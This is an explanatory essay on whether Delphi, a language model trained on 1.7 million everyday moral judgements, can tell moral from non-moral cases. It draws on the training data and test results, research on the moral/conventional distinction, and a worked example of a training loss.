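# Can a machine trained on everyday moral judgements tell moral cases from non-moral ones?

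## What was Delphi trained to do, and what is the question about it?

Delphi is a language model designed to predict how people would judge everyday situations. It returns "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and the University of Washington built it. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues' *Delphi* (2021), a preprint, first described the model and came with a website where visitors could type in a situation and read a verdict. Their journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), compared Delphi with newer models.

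The project belongs to machine ethics, the field that asks whether and how computers could take moral considerations into account. Many earlier proposals had the machine apply a few written principles. Jiang and colleagues thought that this breaks down on ordinary cases, where "it is wrong to lie" can conflict with "it is wrong to hurt your loved ones" and neither rule settles the conflict. They instead gathered a very large number of verdicts on particular situations and trained a network, Delphi, to reproduce the pattern, an approach for which they claim a precedent in the philosopher John Rawls. They call the result descriptive, meaning that Delphi predicts what the people in the sample would think, and they do not claim that those people are right.

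### Three rounds of training

In the first round, Google researchers trained T5-11B, a network with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on a large body of web text. The network learned mainly by filling in stretches of text that the researchers had deleted. This kind of training gives a network a broad command of English and a good deal of incidental knowledge about the world.

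In the second round, a group at the Allen Institute made UNICORN by training T5-11B further on six collections of common-sense questions. One of them, PIQA, is about handling physical objects, and another, SocialIQA, is about how people react to each other. Delphi's builders started from UNICORN because a verdict often depends on knowing how the world works. For example, judging whether it is all right to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what a live wire does. The choice made little difference, at least on the builders' own test. In a later revision of the preprint, Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi told acceptable from unacceptable actions 93.5% of the time when built from UNICORN and 93.3% of the time when built directly from T5-11B.

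In the third round of training, the researchers turned UNICORN into Delphi by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a narrower set of material. They used the Commonsense Norm Bank, which holds 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. At each step the network answered a batch of sixteen situations, and the training procedure adjusted its parameters slightly to bring its answers closer to the recorded ones. Training ran for 400,000 steps, and four passes through the data took about 72 hours.

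Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with 0.1% of the training examples, somewhere over a thousand, and 93.2% with the full set. So much of what it draws on was probably in the network before fine-tuning on the Norm Bank, which taught it the form of the answers and then made them more accurate.

### Where the 1.7 million judgements come from

Jiang and colleagues did not collect the judgements themselves. They merged existing datasets, four of which they discuss in the 2025 article.

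| Dataset | Examples | What it holds | A sample input and the answer on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5M | Rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote about everyday situations | "Change plans if there's a good reason": it's okay |
| Moral Stories | 144k | Short narratives in which a character keeps or breaks a norm | "Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags": it's fine |
| Social Bias Frames | 28k | Online posts, some of them offensive or lewd | "Posting guys, I beat cancer patients": it's bad |
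| ETHICS | 21k | Short first-person scenarios, chosen to be uncontroversial | "I used the food with permission": it's good |

Social Chemistry makes up nearly nine tenths of this material. Its makers took situations from two Reddit forums (one of them for people asking strangers whether they behaved badly), the advice column *Dear Abby* and a collection of very short stories. Crowdworkers then wrote rules of thumb about each situation. Each rule joins a judgement to an action, as in "it's rude" and "running the blender at 5am". The dataset also records twelve attributes for each rule, including how much cultural pressure stands behind it and whether the action is likely to be legal. Delphi's builders used the action, the situation, the wording of the judgement and the attribute for whether the action is good or bad. They left the attributes for legality and cultural pressure out of the training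 examples, though these carry some information about what kind of norm a rule expresses.

The figure of 1.7 million overstates how many separate decisions people made. Delphi's builders used templates to turn the 292,000 rules of thumb in Social Chemistry into about 1.45 million examples, roughly five for each rule. The same action appears on its own, as a question ("Can I change plans if there's a good reason?"), with the situation that prompted it, and as a question about the action in that situation. The builders also negated rules, so "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" yields a second statement with "rude" in place of "kind", which the model should reject.

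The 1.7 million items also include some 28,000 from a fifth dataset, Scruples, which pairs two actions from Reddit anecdotes and records which one people found less ethical. The 2021 version of the project listed Scruples on a par with the other four datasets, and *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), an outside study of Delphi's moral outlook, also lists five sources. By 2025 the builders gave the comparisons less prominence because they did not intend the model to be used for comparing actions.

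Jiang and colleagues describe the annotators who gave these verdicts as primarily educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. The researchers had no direct access to the people who had worked on the original datasets, so they relied on what the earlier papers reported about them. Anyone can read the training code in the repository for Jiang, Hwang and colleagues' *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment* and apply for the Norm Bank with a form there, but they have to ask the lead author for the model.

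### What goes in and what comes out

Delphi accepts input in three formats. In free-form mode, the user describes an action or asks about it, and the model returns a class label and a short phrase. For "ignoring a phone call" it returns the negative class and "it's rude"; for "ignoring an unknown phone call" it returns the neutral class and "it's okay". In yes/no mode, the user enters a claim that contains a judgement, and the model predicts whether society at large would agree. For "women cannot be scientists" it returns "no, women can". In relative mode, which belongs mainly to the 2021 version, the user enters two actions and the model picks the more acceptable one. It ranks speaking loudly in a park above speaking loudly in a library, and stabbing someone with a cheeseburger above stabbing someone over a cheeseburger.

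The free-form class labels are positive, neutral and negative. The builders also call the neutral class "discretionary", because it is for actions that are up to the individual. Their example is eating apples, which is good but has no strong moral implications, so the model's prediction of "discretionary" is reasonable. The class also includes a very different kind of action, such as "Ignoring a phone call from your parents who abandoned you", which is labelled neutral with the phrase "it's okay". Here the label amounts to a judgement that someone with a grievance has done nothing wrong.

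### The headline test

The builders kept part of the Norm Bank out of training and compared Delphi's answers with it. Jiang and colleagues report 92.8% agreement in their 2025 article. GPT-3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, reached 60.2% with no worked examples in its input and 82.8% with them. Its successors GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 79.4% and 79.5% without examples.

These figures compare a purpose-built model with the general models of its day. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and GPT-4 from 2023, and several generations of models have followed, so the figures are not evidence about the models of 2026.

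Delphi's 92.8% and GPT-3's 60.2% come from different measurements, according to the revised preprint. For Delphi, three crowdworkers judged whether each of the model's phrases was plausible, in a sample of 1,000 per format, and the majority decided. They accepted 91.2% of the free-form answers and 94.3% of the yes/no answers, an average of 92.8%. GPT-3 without examples wrote no phrases to rate, so the researchers computed which class label the model gave the highest probability after each situation. This label was right 52.3% of the time in free-form mode and 68.1% in yes/no mode, an average of 60.2%. Delphi scores 93.5% and 98.0% on that automatic measure, so the gap is wider when both models are measured the same way.

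GPT-3 knew more about people's verdicts than its score of 52.3% in free-form mode implies. A program that always gave the most common answer would score 66.1%, and a score below that baseline suggests that the method of questioning was at fault as much as the model. With thirty examples in its input, GPT-3 did write phrases, and crowdworkers accepted 82.8% of them on average. The fairest estimate of Delphi's lead over GPT-3 is ten percentage points, on data from the same pool that Delphi trained on. On a harder set of 2,160 questions, collected from users of the demo and from crowdworkers asked for questions to put to an AI, raters accepted 80.6% of Delphi's answers and 75.8% of GPT-3's.

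The 93.5% accuracy for free-form mode counts the positive and neutral classes as one. In the revised preprint, accuracy falls to 80.4% when Jiang and colleagues keep all three classes separate. The difference between the two figures implies that about two thirds of the errors on the three-class measure are confusions between "good" and "up to you". Jiang and colleagues explain that this boundary is often unclear in the data as well, since many neutral situations have no strong moral implications. This explanation is fair, but it means that the model is least reliable at telling what is morally good from what is morally neutral.

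### Judging, sorting and noticing

All of these tests concern one ability, judging. A person describes a situation, the model gives a verdict, and the researchers check whether people would give the same verdict. Judging is easy to confuse with two other abilities, sorting and noticing. Sorting is deciding whether a situation is a moral matter at all, whatever the verdict on it. Noticing is picking out the morally relevant features of a situation when nobody has asked a moral question.

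Most people would say that a man shouldn't mow his lawn at eleven at night. Whether his fault is a moral one is a separate question. He may wrong the neighbours by keeping them awake, or he may only break a noise ordinance or a conventional norm, a rule that holds because the people on his street have adopted it. Someone can be certain that he shouldn't mow and have no view on whether the matter is moral. It is also possible to be certain that the matter is moral but unsure of the verdict, say because he works double shifts and has no other free hour. Noticing the problem is a separate matter too. Suppose the man asks a friend what blade height suits damp grass, and mentions that he will start after the late news and must steer around the fence by the neighbours' nursery. A friend who brings up the baby has noticed the problem, while one who only recommends a blade height may have missed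 it and still hold sound views on mowing at night.

Lawn-mowing happens to be one of the topics on which Jiang and colleagues list Delphi's answers in the 2021 preprint:

| Input | Class | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Mowing the lawn | neutral | It's expected |
| Mowing the lawn late at night | negative | It's rude |
| Mowing the lawn late at night if your neighbours cannot hear the noise | neutral | It is ok |
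| Mowing the lawn using a mower you steal from your neighbour | negative | It's rude |
| Mowing the lawn when there's no grass | negative | You shouldn't |

Delphi judges these cases well. Its verdict changes, as it should, when the neighbours are out of earshot, and most people would accept the direction of each answer. But it puts theft and a pointless chore in the same class, even though stealing the mower wrongs somebody. Mowing bare earth wastes an evening, so saying "you shouldn't" do it is at most a prudential judgement, one about what is good or bad for the person who acts. Delphi has no class for "not a moral matter", and the neutral class can't serve as one because it includes both eating apples and justified slights to one's parents.

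Delphi's phrases may carry more information than its classes do about the moral domain (the set of matters that count as moral, as opposed to custom, prudence, taste or law). The model returns "dangerous" for throwing a metal ball and "rude" for throwing a meat ball, and these words give some indication of the kind of fault. The tests don't measure this, though. To score the phrases automatically, the researchers mapped about 1,000 of them to either positive or negative, so "rude", "dangerous" and "wrong" all count as the same answer. A model that called the theft of a mower rude could pass this test as easily as one that called it wrong. The human raters decided only whether a phrase was plausible.

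Jiang and colleagues deliberately left out the distinction between moral and non-moral judgements. They cite work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral and conventional norms, so they included judgements of every sort. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the preprint, objects that the resulting system conflates several types of judgement with moral ones. Who is right depends partly on where the moral domain ends, if it has a definite boundary. The test results can't settle this, because they would be the same either way.

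They don't measure noticing, because someone had already noticed the moral issue before Delphi received its input. The 2025 article describes the source datasets as judgements that people gave in response to "morally charged cases", and each one-line description tends to include the detail that decides the verdict, such as "late at night" or "a mower you steal". The 2021 preprint lists perceiving a situation as a separate stage from judging it in any system for machine ethics, and the builders relied on brief written descriptions for that stage. A better test of Delphi could not have measured noticing either. The model gives a verdict on whatever anyone types, so it never has the chance to raise a moral point unprompted or fail to. To look for noticing, researchers need a system that people use for things other than getting moral verdicts.

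## What makes a case moral rather than non-moral?

A model can misclassify a case as moral or non-moral only if there is a correct way to classify it. If people can't agree on which matters are moral, a researcher who grades the model's answers is only comparing them with an opinion. Philosophers have looked for the boundary between moral and non-moral matters by trying to define morality, and since the 1970s psychologists have looked for it by asking people, many of them small children, about broken rules.

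The word "moral" has two opposites, "immoral" and "non-moral", which the philosopher William Frankena distinguished in 1967. A man's belief that he must avenge his brother may be badly mistaken, but it is still a moral belief. A chess player's belief that her rook belongs on an open file is non-moral, even if it is sound. Sorting moral cases from non-moral ones doesn't involve the contrast between moral and immoral.

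In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich recount how philosophers spent decades trying to distinguish the moral from the non-moral without coming close to consensus. Some proposals concerned the form of moral rules. R.M. Hare held that a moral rule can't mention particular people, so it applies to anyone. Others held that moral principles override every other kind, or that people who break them face their neighbours' reproach. Kurt Baier also restricted the content of moral rules, which he said must be for the good of everyone alike. Followers of Wittgenstein denied that any one feature is common to all moral judgements. The philosophers didn't even agree on whether they were describing how people use the word "moral" or recommending how people should use it.

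### The moral/conventional task

Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist, built a test from some of these disputed features. He suspected that children separate morality from convention from early on. His teacher Lawrence Kohlberg thought that they do so only later, and that young children understand "wrong" as little more than "likely to be punished". Turiel's test is now known as the moral/conventional task, and colleagues including Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana used it in many studies.

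The experimenter tells a short story in which somebody breaks a rule and then asks a series of questions about it. Two stock examples are one child hitting another and a child wearing pyjamas to school. The typical answers are as follows:

| Question | Hitting another child | Wearing pyjamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong, and how serious is it? | Wrong and serious | Wrong but less serious |
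| Would it be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it? | Yes | No |
| Would it be wrong at another school, in another country or at another time? | Yes | No |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts the other child | People don't dress like that at school, or you'd get into trouble |

Asking a child whether an act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it tests whether the rule depends on authority. If the head of the school announces a pyjama day, nobody who turns up in pyjamas has done anything wrong, because only the school's rule forbade it. If the head announced that hitting was fine, being hit would hurt the other child just as much. Asking whether the act would be wrong in other places and times tests whether the rule is general. Researchers class a judgement as moral if the child says that the act is wrong whatever the authorities say and wherever it happens, and as conventional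 if the child says that its wrongness depends on both. They separately check whether the child's reasons are moral, such as harm, justice or rights, or conventional, such as custom, authority or social order.

Seriousness is a weaker sign. According to Machery and Stich, Smetana and her colleagues refuse to use punishment ratings to tell moral offences from conventional ones, because people punish both. In a study that Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker presented at a conference in 2002, the two kinds of offence were seen as equally serious, and children's other answers no longer distinguished them either. If that result is sound, some of the contrast in the older studies may come from comparing serious offences with trivial ones.

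The basic result is nevertheless one of the better supported findings in the study of child development. Researchers ran many of these studies from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, and the answers overwhelmingly fell into the two patterns. Most children gave different answers for the two kinds of offence by their fourth birthday. Later studies found the same in adults, in several countries and religions, and in autistic children, but studies of psychopaths had conflicting results.

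From this work, Turiel defined the moral domain in 1983 as covering justice, rights and welfare in people's treatment of one another. His colleagues later added fairness and equality. *Social and Moral Development in Childhood and Adolescence* reports that most developmental scientists accepted a similar definition by the start of this century. Turiel's account makes two claims, and critics have attacked both. The first is that people's answers about authority and generality go together. The second is that people give the moral pattern of answers when, and only when, they see harm, injustice or a violation of rights.

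### Offences without an obvious victim

In 1987 Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller published interviews with orthodox Hindus living around an old temple in Bhubaneswar, India, and with Christians and Jews from a middle-class neighbourhood of Chicago. Both groups thought it morally wrong for a man to kick a sleeping dog. They disagreed about a son who has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death, and about a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either, but the Indians judged both to be serious offences. The Indians' answers to the follow-up questions also fitted the moral pattern, although neither act has an obvious victim.

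Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the Indian participants did see a victim. In the participants' view, a son who eats chicken so soon after his father's death keeps his father's soul from salvation, and fish excites a widow's sexual appetite, which may lead her to offend her husband's spirit. On this reading, the two groups share a moral domain but disagree about what happens after death.

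This is a strong reply, and answering it requires asking people whether they think anyone was harmed. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) did so in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, Or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* They read stories about offensive but victimless acts to 360 adults and children of high and low social status in Philadelphia and the Brazilian cities of Recife and Porto Alegre. In one story a family eats its dog after a car has killed it, and in another a woman cleans her toilet with the national flag. College students at elite universities mostly treated the acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, treated them as moral offences, and their emotional reactions predicted their judgements better than their beliefs about harm did.

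Social class mattered more than country. Haidt reports that variation was much greater within each nation than between Brazil and the United States. People in the same city can therefore disagree about where the moral domain ends, and a sample of annotators that overrepresents educated people will give a narrower domain than a broader sample would.

Haidt and colleagues' questions differed somewhat from Turiel's, though. They asked whether somebody should stop or punish the person, which Turiel's school doesn't count as a test of morality. They also asked whether a foreign country with the custom was doing something wrong, but they didn't ask about authority. Renatas Berniūnas and his colleagues later addressed these differences in studies of Mongolian and Chinese participants, using Haidt-style offences, including defecating in a Buddhist temple, with Turiel-style questions and a question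 about harm. Machery and Stich report that participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many of the acts they themselves called harmless, but consider the cross-cultural question unsettled because these are only two studies.

Religious rules cause a different difficulty, because they can fit one half of the moral pattern without the other. Nucci and Turiel found in 1993 that Orthodox Jewish children thought certain religious rules would hold whatever the authorities said, but didn't extend them to everybody. Mordecai Nisan found that children in traditional Arab villages in Israel showed most of the moral pattern even when judging mixed-sex bathing and calling a teacher by his first name.

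In 1991, Turiel and his colleagues asked American high school and college students about incest, and a substantial number said it would be wrong in any country and under any law. These students typically appealed to what is normal or natural, or to religion and custom, rather than to harm. Their answers about authority and generality met the criteria for a moral judgement, but Turiel's team reserved "moral" for judgements about typical cases of harm and injustice. This preserves the definition, but researchers who do this no longer use participants' answers to decide what is moral.

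Edward Royzman's work gives defenders of the harm account a better reply. Shaun Nichols had argued in 2002 that strong feeling, not harm, explains the moral pattern. Participants in his study thought it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his water glass before drinking from it, even if the host allowed it. When Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron repeated the experiment in 2009 and asked whether the act had affected anyone badly, 71% said that it had affected the other guests. Those who saw harm were more likely to say that the host's permission made no difference. According to Royzman et al. (2011), perceived harm in a broad sense was also the best predictor of who moralised incest between siblings. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) go further, arguing against the idea of harmless wrongs in general because people perceive harm flexibly.

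A flexible notion of harm may no longer exclude anything. A child in pyjamas distracts the class, and that's a harm of sorts too. Royzman and his colleagues answer that the class's annoyance depends on the dress code. If everyone thought pyjamas were fine, nobody would be upset, whereas torturing a puppy would hurt the puppy whatever people thought. This distinction seems right, though it leaves the case of the spitting guest unclear, since the other diners' disgust may or may not depend on their table manners. The distinction also takes some thought to apply. In 2014 Royzman's group found that people who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. The group suggested that this might explain the difference Haidt found between social classes, but they didn't test the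 two classes.

### Harm that people will permit

Critics had challenged other parts of Turiel's account but not his claim about harm. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, tested that claim with a wider range of acts. Earlier studies had used playground acts such as hair-pulling and pushing people off swings, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. Most of the acts in the new study were not of this kind. Kelly and colleagues recruited 1,635 adult volunteers online and showed each one a pair of scenarios from one of nine sets. In six of the sets, the two scenarios differed in whether an authority had allowed or forbidden the act. Participants said whether the act was OK and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9.

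The share who said that it was OK changed in every one of the six:

| Act | OK when allowed | OK when forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in interrogation training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

If harm always produced the moral pattern, the two columns would be about the same. Kelly and colleagues also found that many participants thought it was acceptable to whip a drunken sailor three hundred years ago but not in 2004. Participants also accepted slavery in ancient Greece and Rome more often than slavery in the American South, but the difference was much smaller, at 11% against 7%.

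The size of the effect varies a great deal. Permission made the act acceptable to a majority only in the commando and hitting cases. Six in seven participants still rejected hair-pulling when the authorities allowed it, which is close to what Turiel would predict. In the forbidden versions, a teacher who spanks a pupil against the law and her principal's instructions is disobeying as well as hurting a child, so some participants may have objected to the disobedience. The order in which people saw the two versions also affected their answers in most sets, and Kelly and colleagues weren't sure how to interpret this.

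Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza (2009), in *The morality of harm*, disputed this reading of complex harmful acts, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*. The wider debate produced the defence that harm brings out the moral pattern when people consider it unjust, and that many people may think a permitted spanking is deserved. There is evidence for both parts of this defence. Piazza, Sousa and Holbrook (2013), in *Authority dependence and judgments of utilitarian harm*, asked about physical abuse of a detainee who might give information that would prevent terrorist attacks, and found that the military authority's ruling influenced judgements. In *Folk Moral Objectivism*, a later set of experiments, participants mostly treated a harmful act as objectively and universally wrong when the story made it unjust, and did so much less often when it didn't.

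Critics have also tested acts that are plainly unjust. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, interviewed 237 adults in five small-scale societies (in South America, Fiji, Indonesia and Melanesia), a Ukrainian village and urban California. Participants used a five-point scale to rate the acts in seven stories, including theft, an unprovoked beating of a wife and a rape. They then rated each act again supposing that an authority had called it "not bad", that it had happened long ago or that it had happened far away. In all seven societies, people condemned the acts less when they had happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval clearly reduced condemnation in four societies and had a weaker effect in the same direction in the other three.

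Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa objected that only a minority of participants judged an act less harshly when it was long ago or far away, and that only a minority went from calling it wrong to calling it acceptable. Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) replied in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* that the changes ran heavily in one direction. Participants who condemned an act less outnumbered those who condemned it more by over nine to one when the act was long ago, and by over eleven to one when it was far away. When Fessler and colleagues reduced the ratings to bad or not bad, as their critics wanted, the effect remained in six of the seven societies. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* later reported the same effect in Seoul and Los Angeles.

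Both sides can be right about these figures. People care less about distant wrongs, but most still think theft in a distant country is wrong. Wearing pyjamas where no dress code forbids it isn't an offence at all, so milder judgements of distant theft don't put it in the same category as breaking a dress code.

The cases that Kelly and colleagues used are also evidence against the test more than against the boundary. Whether an officer may whip a sailor is a moral question rather than one of etiquette, even if somebody answers yes. So a researcher can't safely identify moral judgements by asking only about authority. Machery and Stich call it an open question whether the moral pattern marks out a real psychological kind. Stich, a co-author of both Kelly's study and Fessler's, is blunter in the summary of his Canal-U lecture, *The definition of morality*. He holds that the task reveals nothing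 of interest about the definition of morality, and he suspects that there may be no coherent concept to define. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, also doubts that moral judgement is a distinctive kind of judgement.

Nicholas Southwood's paper, also called *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, offers a way to keep the distinction without relying on the authority question. He argues that the usual definitions, by form or by content, face serious difficulties, and that the distinction depends instead on the role social practices play in grounding a judgement. For example, two people might object to a teacher's spanking a pupil, one because the school doesn't allow it and the other because it hurts and humiliates the child. Only the first objection rests on a practice at the school. If Southwood is right, a researcher who sorts descriptions of acts alone will sometimes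 miss the difference, because it lies in people's reasons for judging the acts.

### Prudence, skill, taste and law

This debate mostly overlooks another limit of the moral/conventional task. The experimenter starts with an act that breaks a rule and classifies it as either a moral or a conventional violation, but an act can be a mistake in several other ways.

Delphi's answer to "Drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" was "It's bad", and *A Word on Machine Ethics* objects that this hardly calls for a moral judgement. The judgement is prudential, but it fits the moral pattern on each of Turiel's questions. Drinking the milk would still be a bad idea if a teacher allowed it or if the drinker were in another country, and the reason is that it would harm the drinker by making them ill. Turiel's definition excludes the case because it is limited to how people treat each other, but the questions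 about authority and generality don't exclude it.

Mistakes of skill are similar. A violinist who grips the bow in her fist plays badly in any country, whatever her teacher thinks, so the questions about authority and generality get the same answers as they do for hitting. Only the reason she plays badly, that the notes sound rough, makes the mistake non-moral. Taste is like hitting on authority, since no headteacher can make ugly curtains look nice, but it differs on generality, since most people don't insist that everyone else must find the curtains ugly.

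Law resembles convention on Turiel's questions, because a parliament can repeal a law and the law applies only within a territory. But many acts, such as theft, are both illegal and immoral, and some arbitrary rules acquire moral weight once people rely on them. For example, it doesn't matter morally whether a country drives on the left or the right, but after the country has chosen, someone who drives on the other side puts people's lives at risk. A good sorter therefore has to be able to label the same act both "illegal" and "immoral".

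Religious rules can be harder to classify as moral or non-moral. In the critics' other example, Delphi said that a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee. A believer may see this as obedience to God and so as a moral matter, while an outsider may see it as a rule for members, like the rules of a club.

### What "should" can mean

Much of this confusion comes from the word "should". *A Word on Machine Ethics* points out that many of Delphi's test questions begin with a modal verb such as "should", and draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of such verbs. On this account, "should" has one constant meaning, which the context completes. The context supplies a set of facts that the speakers take for granted and a standard for ranking the possibilities, given those facts. Roughly, "you should do it" is true if you do it in all the best-ranked possibilities. When the standard changes, the answer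 can change too, even if the words and the facts stay the same.

The critics' example is "should I do my homework?" Suppose Maya finds algebra dull and would like to go swimming, but she hopes to study engineering and her teacher has set the exercise for tomorrow. If the standard is what Maya feels like doing, the answer is no. If the standard is her career goal, the answer is yes, because she'll need the algebra. If the standard is the rules, the answer is also yes, because the teacher has set the exercise. Linguists call these the bouletic, teleological and deontic readings. A person who answers "yes" without saying which reading they mean may be giving career advice or stating a duty.

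*A Word on Machine Ethics* says that only the reading by rules could count as an ethical question. That's right, but the reading by rules isn't always ethical. The teacher's deadline is a conventional norm, which the teacher could cancel. If Maya had promised to bring her half of a joint project, and her partner would fail without it, she would owe it to her partner whatever the teacher said. Meeting the deadline and keeping the promise are both duties in the linguist's sense, but only keeping the promise is clearly moral. A model that had correctly worked out that a question was about rules would still have to determine whether it was a moral question.

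### Clear cases and a disputed middle

Jiang and colleagues took the lack of a coherent line between moral and conventional norms as a reason to do without one. But an uncertain boundary is compatible with clear cases on each side of it. Nobody can say at what height a hill becomes a mountain, and Everest is a mountain all the same. The research supports a standard of this sort:

| Kind of case | Examples | How to sort it |
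|---|---|---|
| Unprovoked harm, theft or cheating | Hitting a classmate, stealing a stranger's money | Moral |
| Harm that some people think justified | Spanking a pupil, whipping a sailor | Moral, whatever the verdict |
| Breaking a local rule when nobody is hurt | Pyjamas at school, chewing gum in class | Conventional |
| Mistakes that affect only the person acting | Soy milk with an allergy, a bad grip on the bow | Prudence or skill |
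| Offences whose victim is in dispute | Eating the dead family dog, the widow's fish | Disputed |

A researcher can fairly mark a model wrong in any row but the last if the description gives no unusual reason for the act. For example, wearing pyjamas to a friend's funeral to insult the family is more than a breach of a dress code.

For cases in the disputed row, we can still check how a particular group of people sorts them. Shweder's participants in Bhubaneswar treated a widow eating fish as a moral matter and his participants in Chicago didn't, so a model that classified the case the same way for both groups would be wrong about one of them. Nobody knows how many cases belong in this row. Machery and Stich list offences that people in many cultures take very seriously, including blasphemy, speaking ill of the dead, marrying a cousin and failing to circumcise one's sons, and note that researchers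 have never tried the task on most of them.

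## Why might this training fail to teach the distinction?

Theft is clearly a moral matter and drinking soy milk with a soy allergy clearly isn't, so a model that can sort should get at least these two cases right. There is an argument that Delphi's training does nothing to teach a model this:

1. The Commonsense Norm Bank mixes moral judgements with judgements about manners, health, religion and practical sense.
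2. The recorded answers show whether people approve or disapprove, but not what kind of merit or fault they see.
3. Training adjusts the model only to make the recorded answers more probable.
4. So nothing in the training requires the model to represent whether a case is moral.
5. So the trained model doesn't represent it.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue for something close to steps 1 and 3. Their paper is the conference version of *A Word on Machine Ethics*, the reply to the first Delphi preprint. They argue more broadly that a model trained this way can at best imitate the people who supplied the judgements, and that any such model is unsafe however accurate it is. The argument about sorting uses their premises to reach a narrower conclusion. Most of that argument holds up, but step 5 doesn't follow from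 step 4, because a model can learn things that its training doesn't require.

### The mixture in the data

Talat and colleagues illustrate the mixture with Delphi's own answers. Both versions of their paper cite "It's bad" for soy milk with an allergy and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee if you're a Mormon. The 2022 version adds "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee in pregnancy and "indefensible" for cleaning a toilet bowl with a national flag. They describe these answers as medical advice, religious prescriptions and political positions. In 2021 they accused Delphi's builders of conflating several types of judgement with moral ones, but in 2022 they wrote only that not all of these types "are obviously about morality".

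The milder criticism is more convincing. Coffee in pregnancy may affect the child as well as the drinker's own health. Haidt's participants disagreed about whether misusing the flag in this way was a moral offence. Only the soy milk example is hard for a defender of Delphi to explain away.

The training data are as mixed as these answers suggest. Most of the Norm Bank comes from a dataset built on 104,000 situations, described in *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020). About 62,000 of the situations are titles of posts on two Reddit forums, which largely concern moral quandaries and quarrels. Another 30,000 are sentences from very short stories about everyday life, and 12,000 are titles from the *Dear Abby* archive. The researchers asked crowdworkers to write rules explaining the basics of social norms, as they would to a five-year-old, and one of the rules is "It is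 good to eat when you are hungry". Jiang and colleagues illustrate the topics of the finished Norm Bank with short snippets, including "Christmas music in November" and "smoke detector in your home" as well as "computer science class plagiarizing".

Removing the non-moral cases wouldn't teach a model to tell moral cases from non-moral ones, though. If the builders had deleted every rule about meals, smoke detectors and Christmas music from the Norm Bank, Delphi would have trained on moral cases alone, but it would still have returned a verdict if asked about soy milk. To learn the distinction, a model needs data that contain both kinds of case and label which is which. The critics are right that the Norm Bank mixes the two kinds, but its lack of labels matters more.

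Talat and colleagues point out that this kind of training needs a representative sample of the situations that "require or allow for moral judgments", and that nobody has said how to recognise one. To draw such a sample, the builders would first have had to sort moral cases from non-moral ones.

### Four situations and one loss

A small example shows why the missing marks matter. A network such as Delphi trains by lowering a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit the recorded answers. Talat and colleagues write it as

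$$L = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(j_n \mid s_n)$$

where $s_n$ is the description of a situation, $j_n$ is the answer that an annotator gave, and $p(j_n \mid s_n)$ is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. A model that gave every recorded answer a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The critics had to presume that Delphi used a loss of this sort, because its builders hadn't yet released the details. Later descriptions, in which a T5 network learns to write out a class and a phrase, fit the presumption.

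Suppose the training data consist of four situations:

| Situation | Recorded answer | Kind of matter (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a stranger | Bad | Moral |
| Wearing pyjamas to a funeral | Bad | Conventional |
| Drinking soy milk with a soy allergy | Bad | Prudential |
| Helping a friend | Good | Moral |

Suppose one model, the sorter, represents both the verdict and the kind of matter, while another, the blind model, represents only the verdict. After training, both give the recorded answer a probability of 97% in all four cases. The loss on each case is −ln 0.97, or about 0.03, so each model's total is about 0.12. Because the loss depends only on the probabilities of the recorded answers, the two models would still have equal losses if they gave matching probabilities on 1.7 million examples.

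Suppose instead that the annotators had also recorded what kind of matter each case was, and that the models had to predict it. The sorter could give the right kind a probability of 97% each time, which would add 0.12 to its loss. The blind model could at best give each kind its frequency in the data, a half for moral and a quarter for each of the others, which would add 4.16. Training would then strongly favour the sorter.

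Talat and colleagues reach a similar conclusion even after granting that a model might fit the data well and generalise to new cases. They argue that such a model could at best reproduce the spread of answers that a poll of the same people would give. If the poll asked only whether each act was good or bad, its results would not show which acts were moral matters.

### Do the words say what kind of fault it is?

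The example leaves out the short phrase that Delphi also has to predict, which can carry more information than "bad" does. Suppose the annotators had called hitting a stranger "wrong", the pyjamas "rude" and the soy milk "dangerous". The best the blind model could do is give each phrase a probability of one third in each of the three cases. That would add 3.30 to its loss, and the sorter would then do better than the blind model. So step 2 of the argument is true only if the annotators' words don't closely follow the kind of judgement.

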